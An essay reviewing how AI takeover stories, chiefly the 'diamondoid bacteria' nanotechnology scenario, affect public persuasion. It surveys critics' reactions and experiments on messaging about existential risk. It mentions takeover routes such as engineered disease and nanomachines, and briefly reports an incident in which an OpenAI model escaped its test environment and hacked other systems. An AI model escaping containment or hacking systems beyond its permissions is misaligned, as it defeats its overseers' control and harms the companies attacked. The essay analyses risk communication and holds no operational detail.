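The philosopher Émile Torres is a prominent critic of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. According to titotal, Torres gave "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called the phrase "patently ridiculous". Carlsmith also found the phrase strange, and listed it with whirling knives and paper clips as things that gave the subject an air of "unreality" for him. He still takes the risk seriously, so the oddness alone didn't decide what he believed. Torres already had many objections to the movement and might have rejected the argument whatever example Yudkowsky had used.

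Yudkowsky eventually changed "diamondoid" bacteria to "covalently bonded" bacteria, but this only replaced one objection with another. titotal argued that mistakes like the one about covalent bonds act as a "gullibility filter", because people who know the science or look things up decide that the speaker is talking nonsense and leave, while people who believe anything that sounds scientific stay. If so, the mistakes would do harm beyond losing readers, because the remaining group would be worse at noticing its own errors. titotal had no figures on who had left.

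In another version, on Twitter, Yudkowsky began with algae, which are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves. He suggested that a superintelligence could use the same cellular machinery to build something tougher. This version at least starts from something readers can confirm is real, but the step to something tougher is as doubtful as before.

People also dismiss takeover stories that contain no nanotechnology. The plot of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on an engineered disease, but Barnett and colleagues complained that the book offered parables instead of evidence. In the comments on a review at Understanding AI, one reader mocked the idea that an AI in a data centre could build "an army of DNA thingmajigs" while people were too stupid to turn off the electricity. Another agreed that this was unconvincing, but thought AI might become so important to the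 economy that turning it off would cause enormous damage. A third, a self-described sceptic, wondered whether to take the idea of human-level AI more seriously.

Newspapers and journals have dismissed the risk without mentioning nanobots, so removing nanobots from the scenarios wouldn't have answered them. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates such risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

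These reactions can't show how many readers the nanotechnology story won or lost. Most people who lose interest in an argument or find it convincing don't write about it. If the story put off 50 of 1,000 readers and won over 80, somebody who collected only the hostile posts would see the same posts as if it had won over nobody. Critics may also reject an argument for other reasons and then attack the part that sounds silliest. To measure the effect, researchers have to give different versions of the argument to similar groups of people and compare the results.

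### Experiments on messages about AI risk

The largest such experiments suggest that talk of catastrophe does not backfire on average. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

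The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a 1-to-10 scale, the rise was 0.31, which could easily be chance after correcting for the number of tests. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

The headlines didn't consistently distract people from those present harms either. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, but this didn't happen in the third. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that such results don't show whether the stories distract the institutions that decide what to fund and regulate.

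These stories were mild, though. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, which probably removed most of their strangeness, and headlines are too short to include a plot.

Longer texts can change some opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI, and questioned them before and after they read it. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse. Their answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Readers also had less faith in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37), but the questions on testing were different before and after, which may explain some of the shift. The result on whether humans might lose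 control of AI, the question closest to a takeover story, was inconclusive.

The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI, some of which described it in humanlike terms, such as saying that it "thinks". The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Renaming "diamondoid bacteria" might likewise matter less than what the machines do in the story. But Hou and colleagues tested phrases that people read every day.

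Opinions also shifted at a Harvard talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk among 89 attendees, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more. The study had no comparison group, and few people who find the idea ridiculous would attend such a talk. The audience was not typical of the public, since its median estimate was already 50 per cent before the talk.

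A harder test for campaigners is whether a message beats the alternatives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which in each set were the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst. The researchers, some of whom work for campaigning organisations, think people can't relate to an AI takeover. Their example is swarms of nanomachines taking people apart, which nobody has experienced.

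This is reasonable advice about what to put on a leaflet, but it isn't evidence that talk of extinction repels anyone, because even the lowest-ranked message may still make people more concerned than they were. The study does include one hint that storytelling makes a message less effective. A very short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did badly enough to pull down the average for its whole theme. But this was only one message, and its subject may have been the problem rather than its story form.

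The only evidence directly about science fiction comes from focus groups. Engagious, an American research firm, ran two rounds in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned dials to show their reactions to a script as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first round's script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The firm also admitted in the script that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

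Participants named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, yet they found catastrophic risks much more plausible than the first groups had. So people can notice a resemblance to science fiction and still become more worried. Engagious credits the real incident for the difference. That explanation is probably right, but Engagious changed two things at once, spoke to different people in each round and did not assign them randomly. The incident was also a break-in by software, so it gave participants no reason to believe in molecular machines.

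Concrete details may help most when they come from the reader's own life. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine*, using risks unrelated to AI takeover. People wrote stories with an AI system about how a cut in science funding (1,007 participants) or a cyberattack on satellites (894) would affect them personally. This made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, so a danger can feel closer without much change in people's views on policy. Delayed medical appointments and broken satellite navigation are also easier to imagine in an ordinary day than nanobots in the bloodstream.

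Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing the effect of the story itself. He randomly assigned 111 AI experts to one of four readings, which included a vivid scenario of the near future and a sober summary by a leading researcher. But each reading had only about 28 people, and the texts differed in author and argument as well as vividness. Field's survey also suggests that some experts may dismiss the risk because they haven't encountered the argument for it. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, and the least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. However, people who already doubt the danger also have less reason to read about it.

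None of these researchers compared the same AI takeover story with and without nanobots. That experiment would be fairly cheap. By a standard rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d<sup>2</sup> people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. An experiment with three versions of the story (one with nanobots, one with a virus and one with no method given) would therefore need about 4,800 readers to detect a small difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi recruited that many for their third experiment alone.

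### Whether to leave nanotechnology out

Even without that experiment, there is a decent case for leaving nanotechnology out of a short introduction to AI risk. If the conclusion doesn't depend on it, omitting it doesn't weaken the argument and gives readers one less thing to doubt. The benefit may be small, since the evidence that mentioning nanobots puts people off consists of a few hostile remarks.

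Choosing examples this way also assumes that writers can guess what an audience will accept. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll meant to find out whether the arguments its organisers found weakest would also fail with the American public. They ran the poll four times and called the results "very confusing".

The main objection to substituting a more believable scenario is that it can be dishonest. Suppose a writer thinks an AI would most likely use nanotechnology, but writes about a virus because readers find viruses easier to believe. The virus may be a good example of how people could die, but it isn't why the writer expects them to, so readers can't check the writer's actual reason. This matters most for claims about speed. A writer who warns that an AI could win within a week is relying on something about as fast as nanotechnology,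 and a story about robots that take years to build doesn't support that warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoided the problem by giving their real expectation in the book's online supplement, but at least one reader still misunderstood it. A sentence beside the story would reach more people than the supplement, and could also explain why the argument doesn't depend on the machines.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, lists the association with science fiction as one reason people might give AI safety less attention than it deserves. But its remedy includes checking that researchers feel comfortable telling one another and the public what they honestly think. If experts keep quiet about ideas that sound strange, other people can't find out how many experts believe those ideas, or why.

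Trippenbach and colleagues' advice raises the same problem in a stronger form. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children partly because this could build support for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They published this plan openly, so it is hardly a trick. But voters who ask for protection from chatbots may get a law on children's chatbots that does nothing to prevent a takeover. The second script that Engagious tested avoided this problem by starting with jobs and harm to children, moving on to the escaped model, and only then raising the possibility of AI threatening humanity by itself.
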